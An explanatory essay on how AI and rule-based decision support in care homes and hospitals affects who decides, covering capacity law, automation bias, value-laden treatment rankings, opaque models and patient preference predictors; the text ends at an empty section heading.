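# Human autonomy and person-centred decisions when AI recommendations shape care

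## Who decides in care, and where software enters

Care homes, hospitals and home-care agencies use software to help staff make decisions about older, disabled and ill people, such as who is likely to fall, who needs a doctor today and how many hours of help someone should get. These programs, called decision support systems, give staff an alert, a score, a classification, a recommendation or a draft to use in making the decision. Some are artificial intelligence in the current sense, meaning models that have learned from data. Others are much simpler, such as a questionnaire scored with a points table.

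Both kinds can change who decides. A resident (a person living in a care or nursing home) who likes to walk to the garden alone may have to stop because of her falls score. The care worker who has watched her do it safely for a year may find that her knowledge no longer counts. Judging what either of them has lost requires knowing who made the decision before the software was introduced, and in a care home that is rarely one person.

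### An ordinary week

Mrs Pryce, a hypothetical resident of an English care home with nursing, is 84 and has moderate dementia. She walks with a frame, and her daughter visits on Sundays.

In principle, care home residents decide when they get up. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for States and Long Term Care Facilities* (1989), as amended to July 2026, explicitly gives them the right to choose their own schedules, including when they sleep and wake. But in practice the care worker may decide, because she has other people to wash before breakfast.

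Small choices like this make up much of autonomy in care. *How is autonomy supported for people with dementia* (Van der Weide, Lovink and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Dutch dementia units, adopts a definition that suits people who depend on others. It treats autonomy as a capacity to influence one's surroundings and make decisions, whether or not one can carry them out unaided, and says this capacity develops in relationships. By this definition, Mrs Pryce can exercise autonomy by picking the blue cardigan, even though she cannot manage buttons. A 2024 article, *Key professional stakeholders roles in promoting older people's autonomy in residential care*, puts more weight on carrying out decisions and also counts the freedom to decline. On that view, she has little autonomy over the cardigan if nobody fetches it.

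For *The influence of the practice environment on sharing decision making*, Marriott-Statham, Hardiman and colleagues (2026) interviewed five residents and six nursing staff in one Australian care home and watched staff at work. One care worker said that she respects a resident's refusal to take a tablet, tells the registered nurse and writes it down. The nurse then works out whether the refusal matters clinically and whether to involve the doctor.

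Whether the refusal stands depends on Mrs Pryce's decision-making capacity, her ability to understand, weigh and communicate this decision at this time. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the law in England and Wales, staff must assume she has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. Before treating her as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help her, and they may not treat her as incapable merely because her decision is unwise. She lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice by any means. Retaining the information for a short time can be enough. Her diagnosis alone does not determine whether she has capacity. According to the Act's *Explanatory Notes*, a person may lack capacity in one matter and not in another,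 and the loss may be temporary. Mrs Pryce may be able to refuse a tablet but unable to weigh the sale of her house. During an infection she might be unable to make either decision, then regain capacity within days.

Under NHS England's *Providing proactive care for people living in care homes*, every home has a weekly round, and every resident helps draw up a personal care plan within seven working days of arriving. At Wednesday's round, the doctor suggests a blood-pressure medicine that may make Mrs Pryce dizzy. The doctor decides whether to offer it, and Mrs Pryce, if she has capacity, decides whether to take it. In shared decision-making, the two of them exchange what they know and care about, and settle on a choice together. Marriott-Statham and colleagues prefer "sharing" to "shared" because in a care home the exchange goes on for months and covers far more than treatments.

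On Thursday the staff meet to discuss the garden. Suppose Mrs Pryce cannot weigh the risk of walking there alone. A surrogate, usually a relative or legal representative, must then decide for her. Her daughter does not become one just by being next of kin. If Mrs Pryce earlier gave her a lasting power of attorney for welfare, the daughter can decide, but only on matters for which her mother lacks capacity, and only in her mother's best interests. That means considering her mother's beliefs, values, and past and present wishes, and encouraging her to take part as far as she can. Without that document, the staff must normally consult the daughter, but those providing the care may act on their own reasonable belief about Mrs Pryce's best interests.

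On Friday the local council, which pays part of the fees, writes that it wants to review how much care she needs. The home can send evidence and the daughter can object, but neither can set the amount, which will determine whether anyone is free to walk to the garden with her.

Many people had a say that week, but fewer had decision authority, the recognised power to make a decision and have it take effect. Person-centred care is the ideal meant to guide them all. It means planning care around what the individual values, prefers and has lived through, as well as diagnosis and risk. The American rules go further and define it as a focus "on the resident as the locus of control".

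### What limits choice without any software

Homes fall short of that ideal for reasons unrelated to computers, including routine. On the Dutch units, van der Weide and colleagues saw staff reluctant to delay lunch by half an hour for residents' activities because it cut into their own break. The organisation's policy was to offer residents a place at their care meetings, but teams regularly met without them, citing dementia and lack of time. One professional conceded that some residents could probably have told the team about preferences it did not know of. A 2025 systematic review, *Dignity of Older Adults in Long-Term Care Facilities*, reports similar routines more widely, with fixed times for bathing and even for using the toilet.

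One effect of short staffing is that residents stop asking for things. Residents who see that staff are busy do not request more food even when they want it, according to *Mealtime situations in nursing homes from the residents' perspective*, a 2025 review. In the Australian home, a resident named Isabella described waiting undressed in the bathroom for a long time after a nurse promised to come back but went to someone else. The experience affected how comfortable she felt about later decisions. A record of choices offered and refused would show neither the requests residents held back nor Isabella's discomfort.

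Marriott-Statham and colleagues also found that care workers spent the most time with residents and knew them best but had little say in decisions, while registered nurses had the clinical authority but much less time for conversation. A system that sends its output to the nurse's screen therefore reaches someone who can act on it but may not know Mrs Pryce well enough to notice that it doesn't suit her.

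Fear of what might go wrong also influences these decisions. When a resident wanted something hazardous, Dutch staff and relatives looked for risk-free substitutes, and generally saw this as helpful. Nursing assistants in Hunan, China, also feared for themselves. In *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, they told interviewers that they worried about family complaints, managers' criticism and financial penalties after an accident. Many let residents do things alone only when they could supervise them.

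Asking residents more questions does not always give them more autonomy. Relatives in a 2024 interview study, *A qualitative study of family members' perspectives regarding decision-making*, thought staff left residents too many decisions, and the wrong ones. One described a woman who could turn down food in the evening and then have very low blood sugar by morning. On the Dutch units, some residents found constant questions tiring, and a relative said that an educated guess by someone else gave her mother peace of mind.

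These are mostly small interview studies. The Australian team excluded anyone who had a substitute decision-maker, and the Dutch team could not interview residents because of their cognitive condition. The studies can show how residents lose choice, but not how often. They also provide a baseline for judging the effect of software. If residents have little say in a home that uses a falls algorithm, that may be because of the algorithm, or they may have had little say before it was introduced.

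### What the software produces

The outputs come in five main forms, and all of them could turn up in Mrs Pryce's week:

- An alert is a signal that something has happened or crossed a limit, such as a bed sensor that sounds when she gets up at night, or a warning that two of her medicines interact.
- A risk score is a number for how likely an event is, for instance a fall in the next month.
- A classification puts her in a category ("high dependency", "funding level 4"), often with consequences attached to the category.
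- A ranked recommendation is a list of actions in order of preference: a walking aid first, then supervised walks, then a move to a room near the nurses' station.
- Generated text is a draft, such as a care plan or a summary of the week's notes, for a nurse to correct and sign.

Outputs later in this list tend to contain more of the decision. A nurse who hears an alert still has to work out what to do, while a nurse given a finished care plan has to find a reason to change it. Someone else has also already chosen which outcomes count in the plan. A falls score, for example, does not include missed walks.

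Software in any of these forms may use fixed rules or a learned model. People write fixed rules themselves, for example by assigning points for a previous fall and for poor eyesight, then labelling anyone above a certain total "high risk". In *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) describe older clinical systems as rule-based tools that checked drug interactions, helped with doses and raised alerts at set thresholds. These systems did not adapt, gave no explicit measure of their own uncertainty, and often needed a human to sort out complicated cases. Developers fit a learned model to past records, and it picks up statistical patterns that nobody wrote down. Systems that generate text are also learned models.

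The difference between a points table and an AI model matters a great deal if Mrs Pryce's daughter wants to challenge the result. She can read the table and say that the eyesight answer is out of date because her mother has had her cataracts removed. She will find it harder to dispute the output of a model whose developers may struggle to explain a single score. The difference has much less effect on who decides, because if the funder pays strictly by category, a points table constrains everyone in the building as much as the most advanced AI could.

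### Bias and complacency

Much of the vocabulary for what goes wrong when people use automated advice comes from aviation. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which the automation created opportunities for error. They used "automation bias" to mean errors people make when they treat automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Some pilots later remembered seeing confirming cues that had not been there.

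Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a simpler test with 80 students at a simulated flight display. Half had a monitoring aid, and Skitka's team warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid did better.

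Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, and so to follow it when it is wrong. A nurse sees redness on Mrs Pryce's heel, reads "low risk" on the pressure-sore score, and decides the redness is harmless. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, and Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built both into a simulated prescribing system for medical students. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a prescriber sees a false warning and withholds a safe medicine the patient needs. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a prescriber orders two drugs that interact dangerously and no warning appears.

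Automation complacency means that people check a system less because they assume it is working well. A night worker who has relied on Mrs Pryce's bed sensor for six months stops looking in on her, and so doesn't learn that the sensor has come unplugged. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. These conditions are common in a care home at six in the morning.

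Complacency and automation bias overlap. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found both in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

### Three ways to lose the decision

Bias and complacency explain only some of the cases in which software ends up deciding. In the garden example, the system rates Mrs Pryce at high risk of falling and recommends that she no longer walk alone. Her nurse could in principle override the recommendation, which means making a different decision that takes effect in its place, not just noting disagreement in the file.

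The nurse may defer to the recommendation, reading it and signing without going to watch Mrs Pryce walk, even though nobody would have objected had she done otherwise. Automation bias or a busy morning can cause this. So can deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after a period of working with automated help. A nurse who has assessed falls only by score for years may have no view of her own to compare with the recommendation. Mrs Pryce can also defer, if she gives up her walk because "the computer" advised against it.

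Or the nurse may disagree with the recommendation but follow it because the organisation penalises disagreement. Policy lets her override it, but she has to write a justification, her manager counts overrides each month, and if Mrs Pryce falls, the file will show who ignored the warning. The Hunan assistants were already restricting residents under similar pressure, with no algorithm involved. This looks the same as deference in the system's records, because both appear as an accepted recommendation. To tell them apart, someone has to ask the nurse what she thought, in conditions where she can answer safely.

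In the third case the rules forbid an override. This is most likely where money is involved. An assessor enters the answers, the software assigns a category, and the funder pays by category. This problem came before a public inquiry in the case of Australia's home-care algorithm. Even if the assessor is attentive, experienced and unafraid, her judgement cannot change the category. Paper documents can bind people in the same way. A nurse in Marriott-Statham and colleagues' study was supposed to send a resident's advance care directive (written instructions about future treatment) with the ambulance. When residents whose directive ruled out hospital changed their minds, she lied to the crew that no directive existed, because otherwise they might not take the person. This got residents to hospital but left the rule unchanged.

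A common safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, so that a person must review or approve an automated output before it takes effect. How well this works depends on which of the three problems is present. More time and better information might help a nurse who defers, but they do little for one who fears the consequences and nothing for one who has no power to change the result. The human in the loop is also usually a member of staff. If the nurse overrules the score and then decides about the garden without asking Mrs Pryce, the nurse has regained her own authority, but Mrs Pryce still has no say in the decision.

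## Arguments about whose values a recommendation carries

Ranking treatments requires a measure of what makes one better than another, and someone has to choose that measure. In 2019, philosophers began arguing about IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) describes how IBM engineers developed it with oncologists at a New York cancer centre. The program used the patient's record to sort possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended). It ranked them using statistics on disease-free survival, the time people live without signs of the cancer.

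### One goal for every patient

Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, objected that a ranking like this imposes a goal on patients who may not share it. She wrote that the values behind the list are not the individual patient's, and that nothing in the program encourages doctor or patient to notice that the order depends on values, so the computer may seem to be "figuring out the right answer". Di Nucci quotes her argument in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* before arguing against it.

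Suppose two women have the same advanced cancer. One wants to live as long as possible, and the other would give up some months to stay out of hospital. An AI that ranks treatments by expected survival gives them the same list. Their doctor can still ask what they want after seeing the list, but McDougall thinks that is too late, because a patient who can only react to a ranking has a smaller part in the decision than one whose values determined it.

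Her remedy is value-flexible design, in which software ranks the options by what the individual patient wants. The second woman would state her wish first, and gentler treatments would move up her list. A care-home equivalent might be a falls program that, before producing a plan, asks Mrs Pryce what she would most hate to give up. If a nurse answers from memory, though, the plan reflects the nurse's idea of Mrs Pryce, and if nobody answers, the program needs a default, which also reflects somebody's values.

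Critics call the imposed goal "AI paternalism" or "machine paternalism". *Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines paternalism as acting in someone's best interests against their expressed preference. It is soft when the person lacks the capacity or information to judge those interests, and hard when the person is competent and informed. If Mrs Pryce understands the danger and staff still stop her garden walks because of a falls score, that is hard paternalism. The staff are the paternalists, although the score may make them feel that they are only reporting a fact.

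The label "paternalism" misses some of the worst cases, because a paternalist means well by the person. Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, gives the example of a scheduling algorithm that serves a hospital's goal of seeing as many patients as possible. It may favour short visits and automatic discharge, which leaves doctors less time to talk and patients less chance to take part in decisions. Kohane, in Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, has a similar worry about systems that developers train with human feedback, where people's reactions teach the model how to respond. The feedback can amplify the values of physicians, administrators or insurers. A care plan drafted by such a model could lean towards cheaper care without containing a recognisable value judgement.

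Even a plain alert contains a value judgement. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, point out that patients differ in how they feel about false alarms and missed cases, while a diagnostic tool with a built-in threshold treats everyone alike. Simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. If a warning always prevents a fall, and the designers count a missed fall as nine times as bad as a needless warning, then warning makes sense when 9 × p is greater than 1 − p, where p is the chance of a fall. The alarm should therefore sound above a 10% chance. A patient who hates having staff follow her about, and counts the two mistakes as equally bad, would want no alarm below 50%, even if she agreed with the designers about how likely she is to fall.

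### Can advice impose anything?

Di Nucci thinks McDougall mistakes advice for a decision. On his account, Watson supplied evidence quickly, and the doctor and patient then decided. He holds that patients have a right to take part in the decision, but not in working out the medical evidence behind it. He also objects that she calls the program AI when it is only machine learning. This objection does little to weaken her argument, because a ranking based only on survival raises the same problem whatever the software is called.

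The distinction between advice and decision is sound, but a list with a green section at the top already partly makes the decision. Di Nucci and two colleagues largely concede this in their later chapter, noting that Watson produced its own answer to the question it was supposed to help doctors answer. They describe a continuum of uses, from giving the program very little say to giving it full control over what the doctor recommends. A clinic's place on that continuum depends on how people there behave. A nurse who signs whatever appears on the screen has given the program most of the control, even if the manual says "decision support".

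Di Nucci also replies, more convincingly, that doctors have always framed choices and pressed for the options they favour, so there is no reason to worry only when a computer does it. Human professionals do impose their values without algorithms, as the Dutch care staff did when they replaced residents' risky wishes with risk-free substitutes. Di Nucci hopes that the supposed neutrality of algorithms might even counter this problem, though he adds in a note that programmers can build human bias into software.

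Ranking treatments by survival isn't neutral, however. Watson's recommendations also didn't always match local practice in other countries. Di Nucci and his colleagues cite a comparison in Thailand in which the program and local oncologists agreed in 83% of cases overall but 78% of stomach cancer cases, partly because the oncologists preferred non-American guidelines. The comparison counted a match even when the doctors' choice appeared only in the amber section. Even perfect agreement with the doctors would not have been evidence that Watson's recommendations matched patients' preferences.

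Software changes how many patients a preference affects. One doctor who overvalues survival affects that doctor's patients, and the next doctor may lean the other way. A program applies the same preference wherever it is used. This is also a reason for some optimism, because if someone can find a mistaken weight, the program's owners can correct it once for everybody, which nobody can do with the habits of a thousand doctors.

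Di Nucci argues that machine learning is well placed to take individual values into account, certainly better than overworked oncologists. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship* also allows that some AI tools may increase patients' autonomy and so support shared decision-making. According to Hofmann, software could do this by gathering and explaining information, showing people options they did not know they had, simulating what would follow from each, and exposing how someone else has framed a choice. A resident whose doctor has four minutes for her might learn more from a program that can answer the same question six times.

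That is a real gain in autonomy, but "personalised" advice can be fitted to a patient's body or to her values. A program can take account of her kidneys, age and genes without any information about what she wants. More clinical data improves its forecast for her, but doesn't ensure that the advice serves her goals. McDougall never denied the technology's potential. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) replies that her argument was not apocalyptic, and that systems like Watson bring both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making. By this point, she and her critic disagree less about what software could do than about whether designers should get credit for it before they have done it.

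Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, try to make the dispute more practical. They place value-flexible design within value-sensitive design, an established method in which designers identify the values a technology affects, study the people involved and look for technical ways to support those values. They also propose that Watson's effect on autonomy could be estimated by measuring value-congruence, or how well a choice fits what the patient cares about. Researchers can use the same measure to evaluate patient decision aids, which are materials that help people choose between treatments.

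Checking for value-congruence would expose a tool that keeps steering people who care most about comfort towards aggressive treatment. But it can't distinguish a person's own choice from a correct guess about what they want. If the falls program correctly infers that Mrs Pryce loves the garden, and staff take her there without asking, congruence is perfect even though she has decided nothing. Debrabander and Mertes also use the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy, which concerns making up one's mind, and practical autonomy, which concerns being able to act on the result. Better rankings mainly help with the first, and do not free anyone to walk with Mrs Pryce.

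Di Nucci ends with the worry that the remedy of mixing a patient's values into a program's calculations may make its advice opaque and no longer purely medical, so that doctor and patient could not responsibly rely on it. This is a good objection to a program that prints only a final ranking. It is weaker if the program shows the medical estimates separately from the weights given to the patient's values and lets people change those weights.

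### Pureed or ordinary food

An illustrative case shows what that separation would look like. Mr Hale, another hypothetical resident, has trouble swallowing, so food can go into his lungs and cause pneumonia. Say that his risk of pneumonia over some period is 0.10 if he eats pureed food and 0.20 if he eats ordinary food. On a scale from 0 to 1, he puts his enjoyment of pureed food at 0.3 and of ordinary food at 0.9. These numbers are invented. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight on enjoyment:

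score = w × enjoyment − (1 − w) × risk

Pureed food scores 0.3w − 0.10(1 − w), and ordinary food scores 0.9w − 0.20(1 − w). Ordinary food scores higher when 0.6w is greater than 0.10(1 − w), or when w is above 1/7 (about 0.14). Pureed food scores higher only if a point of risk matters to Mr Hale more than six times as much as a point of enjoyment.

A designer whose tool scores only pneumonia risk has set w to zero. The scores are then −0.10 and −0.20, and pureed food ranks first for every resident, however much they enjoy toast. The designer may never have thought about enjoyment, and the nurse who reads "pureed diet recommended" cannot tell that a weight of 0.15 would have reversed the advice.

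That tool ignores what people in disability and aged care usually call "dignity of risk", the idea that people need room to take chances for the sake of things they value, and that shielding them from every danger takes away part of their standing as adults. Hofmann quotes a critic who makes the same point about AI, that systems calibrated to avoid harm at all costs "implicitly deny the moral legitimacy of voluntary risk-taking". The principle doesn't make every risk acceptable. Mr Hale himself must want the toast, and he must have whatever help he needs to understand what might happen. A home does not respect his dignity if it serves him ordinary food because nobody had time to puree it, or if it leaves him to eat it alone when sitting with him would make it safer.

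When w is stated openly, Mr Hale and his nurse can argue about the right thing. But the formula omits a great deal, including uncertainty about its inputs. The risk figures would come from other people, and if his true risk with ordinary food were 0.40, the switching point would rise from 1/7 to 1/3. If a better cook raised pureed food to 0.6 on his scale, ordinary food would need a w above 1/4. The scale is also imprecise, since few people could say whether lunch is a 0.6 or a 0.7, and their answer might depend on who they ate with.

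"Risk" in the formula covers both a week of antibiotics and death in hospital, which Mr Hale may regard very differently. He may also want an option that isn't on the list, such as soft food on weekdays and a proper roast when his son visits, and changing w can't add it.

Some values rule out an option whatever its benefits. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* discusses a Jehovah's Witness with extremely low haemoglobin for whom a system recommends a blood transfusion. The advice is medically accurate, but it leaves out the patient's religion and the stigma that might follow. A patient like this may not be willing to trade her faith for any chance of survival. To represent her refusal, the program would have to remove transfusion from the list of options, because if it gave her faith any finite weight, a large enough medical benefit would outweigh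 it.

The formula's most important omission is who decides. Suppose the tool uses a w of 0.5, which happens to be right for Mr Hale, and the kitchen sends up ordinary food without asking him. He gets the lunch he would have chosen, without having made the choice. People can use a formula to work out what follows from his values, but he may still want to say yes himself, or to change his mind after his first chest infection.

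### Advice that nobody can explain

Unlike Mr Hale's formula, the systems that Bjerring and Busch discuss in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* are ones nobody can read, such as deep neural networks with millions of numerical settings. They assume that these systems will become more accurate and knowledgeable than any doctor. A doctor who knows this is then obliged to follow them, other things being equal, just as a general practitioner should follow a specialist on how to interpret a scan. But patient-centred medicine also requires doctor and patient to share information and deliberate together. A doctor who cannot find out why the system recommends something cannot explain it to the patient, so the patient cannot make an informed choice.

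Bjerring and Busch give the example of a woman called Mary. A network gives her a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer, and she asks why her risk is so high. The doctor can only say that the network has an excellent record. In a second version, the network ranks treatments and puts removal of both breasts first, but Mary would much prefer hormone treatment. Her doctor can explain the side effects of each option but not why her preferred treatment scored badly, and Bjerring and Busch think she needs to know this to decide rationally.

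They reject the idea that the conflict is about Mary's values. As long as the system is only an aid, she and her doctor can discuss what she wants and look for an alternative. Their complaint therefore differs from McDougall's, and a tool can have either fault without the other. A points table for pneumonia risk could be completely transparent and still leave out enjoyment, while an opaque network could give Mr Hale good risk estimates to weigh according to his own values.

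Medicine already uses drugs that work for unknown reasons, as Bjerring and Busch acknowledge. They reply that a doctor can at least tell the patient who took part in the drug's trials and how the researchers measured its effect, whereas a network might rely on an unintelligible mixture of education, distance to work, coffee, hair colour and holidays in Italy. But researchers can test a network too, and report whom they tested it on and how often it was wrong. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, note that one can check a model's reliability and fairness against a large enough set of cases without knowing how it works. A doctor could then tell Mary roughly what she would hear about a poorly understood drug. She still wouldn't get an answer to "why me?", and Bjerring and Busch are right that this can matter for a decision as large as hers. They admit that their cases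 are extreme and that many medical systems will be much less opaque.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, observe that accuracy suits treatment recommendations less well as a measure than it suits diagnoses. A network can be more accurate than a nurse at predicting whether Mr Hale will get pneumonia, but it makes little sense to call it more accurate about whether he should eat toast. The obligation to follow the better system is therefore limited, because a duty to believe its forecast does not oblige the nurse to serve him puree.

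Explanations are still useful, but philosophers disagree about how useful. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, finds authors on both sides and little empirical data on whether explanations support autonomy in practice. Whether they help staff catch wrong advice is a separate, experimental question. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue instead that shared decision-making requires decisions that someone can justify to the patient, meaning decisions compatible with her values and preferences. For most residents this seems the better demand. Mr Hale may not care which variables raised his score, but he is entitled to a reason for giving up his food that takes account of how much he likes it.

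### Choosing alone and choosing with others

In most of these arguments, the patient takes in information, compares it with her values and decides. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in dementia research* (Ko and Cho, 2026), a synthesis of 18 earlier reviews, describes the corresponding principle in standard bioethics as a right to self-rule, free from controlling interference by others. Treating autonomy as independent choice in this way raises useful questions about Mr Hale, such as whether he understands the danger and whether anyone is pressuring him. It also protects him if he has mild dementia and staff assume too quickly that he can't choose.

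If a patient's dementia worsens until he cannot weigh the risk of pneumonia, independent choice is of little further use to him. Someone else decides, perhaps by guessing from what he used to want. Software that predicts the wishes of people who have lost capacity is meant to improve that guess.

The Dutch dementia study's definition of autonomy already leaned towards a different idea, relational autonomy, which Hofmann describes as the view that relationships, social interactions and wider institutions significantly influence a person's capacity to govern himself. For someone with advanced dementia, this changes what counts as respecting him. Mr Hale pushes the puree away and reaches for his neighbour's toast. A care worker who has eaten with him every day for a year sees that this isn't confusion, asks for a softer version and sits beside him while he tries it. He could not have passed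 a capacity test about pneumonia, but with her help he influenced his lunch.

Judged this way, a tool can do harm even when its recommendation is right. If staff stop offering Mr Hale food because his record is marked "pureed", they also stop seeing what he reaches for. Hofmann warns that AI systems can crowd out relationships, impose norms and marginalise some voices. AI systems might also help, for instance by recording that he eats well beside one particular friend, or by showing him photographs of two meals so that he can point to one. Schönfelder, Cleland and colleagues (2026), in *The application of artificial intelligence in the context of person-centred care*, think AI could free nurses' time for patients by taking over paperwork, but warn that managers who use it mainly for efficiency may squeeze out relationships. The outcome depends heavily on how a home uses the hours it saves.

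One weakness of relational autonomy is that people who help Mr Hale decide can mistake their own wishes for his. A son who says "Dad and I have always decided these things together" may have supported his father's choices, or he may have imposed his own for forty years. Even when full independence is impossible, the idea of independent choice is useful because it keeps staff asking whether Mr Hale can refuse what the people around him want. With dementia, that may mean treating a closed mouth as a refusal.

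### Whether staff discretion matters in itself

The care worker who fetched the toast needed some freedom to depart from the record. One common argument is that this freedom matters only for what it does for the person receiving care. Lim and colleagues defend "critical engagement", in which staff examine a system's reasons and decide whether to change their own minds. In their example, a doctor plans one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it, learns of a genetic link to a disease that she had overlooked, and revises her plan. In another case, she might find that the model had made a false connection and reject its advice. Lim and colleagues explicitly treat critical engagement as having instrumental value, because it improves staff's judgement and patients' outcomes.

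Pozzi and colleagues give another reason of this kind, using an imagined 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, who has heard the patient's worries about earlier bad experiences with these drugs, favours close monitoring. That information may never fit into the system's categories. Pozzi and colleagues conclude only that such a disagreement can itself bring out something worth knowing, not that doctors should always win.

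If staff discretion is purely a means of helping the person receiving care, it should lose its value when it stops helping. Suppose Mr Hale, who has capacity, chooses ordinary food and the tool recommends it too, but a nurse overrules him because puree makes her less anxious. Her authority is worth nothing to him there, and it is hard to see what else could justify it. The argument that discretion is purely a means fits this case. Any account that gave discretion a value of its own would imply that there was some value in the nurse's use of it, even though she stopped a man with capacity from eating the food he chose.

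Even if a tool always got the resident's wishes right, something would probably be missing for Mr Hale if staff simply carried out its instructions. When he holds out his plate, he is asking a person for something, and a care worker who may only follow the tool's instructions cannot agree or suggest a compromise. If autonomy is partly relational, her freedom to respond to him is part of his autonomy, as well as a way to get him better lunches. Her discretion would then be valuable to him however accurate the software was.

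Staff also have claims of their own. Schönfelder and colleagues count nurses among the persons in person-centred care, along with patients and relatives, and include their well-being among its aims. A nurse should have some power over a result if her manager will blame her for it. She also shouldn't have to spoon puree into the mouth of a man who keeps turning away if she believes it is wrong. These claims would hold even if respecting them did nothing for residents. They support a right to object, to have a manager listen and sometimes to step back from a task, but they give her no authority over what Mr Hale eats.

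## Tests of software that predicts what a person would choose

If a patient's heart stops, nobody can ask him whether he wants resuscitation, so someone else has to decide. In many countries that person should use substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made in these circumstances if he still had capacity. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) splits this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should decide the same way. Prediction software can only help with the factual question.

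*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes a widely accepted order for surrogate decisions. Surrogates should first follow any wishes the patient expressed in advance, ideally in an advance directive. If there are none, they should use substituted judgement, which means working out what he would have wanted from his values and past choices. If they know nothing about these, they should do what is best for him. English law instead treats past wishes as one of several considerations in judging best interests.

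### How often relatives guess right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies. In each study, researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and separately asked their surrogates to guess the answers. The studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were wrong about a third of the time. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive, so the review is a poor guide to how well surrogates predict everyday preferences, such as what to eat or whether to walk in the garden.

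Later evidence gives similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a review of studies that asked about dementia and other cognitive impairment, found a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. The evidence is less clear on whether talking beforehand helps. In a 1994 study from that review, surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were markedly more accurate. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025) describes research in which such conversations mainly made surrogates less likely to answer "don't know" and did not reliably make their answers correct.

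A high accuracy rate may be weak evidence of skill at predicting individual choices. A 2013 study, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, presented hypothetical strokes to 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one scenario, surrogates guessed correctly 96% of the time whether the patient would choose a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

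Researchers can correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement is how often the two sets of answers would match if they were unrelated but each kept its own share of yeses. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the drug scenario, chance agreement is about 0.951, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. In another scenario, about joining a drug trial, kappa was −0.02.

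### Two designs for a predictor

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would first survey many people about their background, health, attitudes and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would then learn which characteristics go with which preferences. When a patient lost the capacity to decide, staff would enter that patient's characteristics and get a probability, for example that 70% of similar people would refuse a ventilator.

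Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the prediction. Doctors and relatives could discuss it, or it could serve as a "weak default" that applies unless the surrogate objects, or as a "strong default" that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. Mr Hale's son would have a very different degree of authority in each case, even if the predicted probability were the same. Under the strong default, he would have to make a compelling case against the prediction before his own judgement counted.

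In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a preference predictor that learns from the individual patient. Developers would start with a large language model, which is software already trained on a large amount of general text. They would train it further on the patient's own emails, blog posts or social media, and on health records that mention what he values. They might also use his answers to hypothetical treatment choices, collected during routine care. While he still had capacity, he could say which sources the model should use and how much weight each should have. Once he lost capacity, doctors or relatives could use this "digital psychological twin" to predict what he would choose.

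Both designs have been discussed much more than used. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) reports that no clinic had adopted any such predictor 18 years after the idea first appeared. It attributes this to designers treating the tools as high-tech copies of advance directives that give a few general answers whatever the setting or timing. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own design.

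### The tests so far

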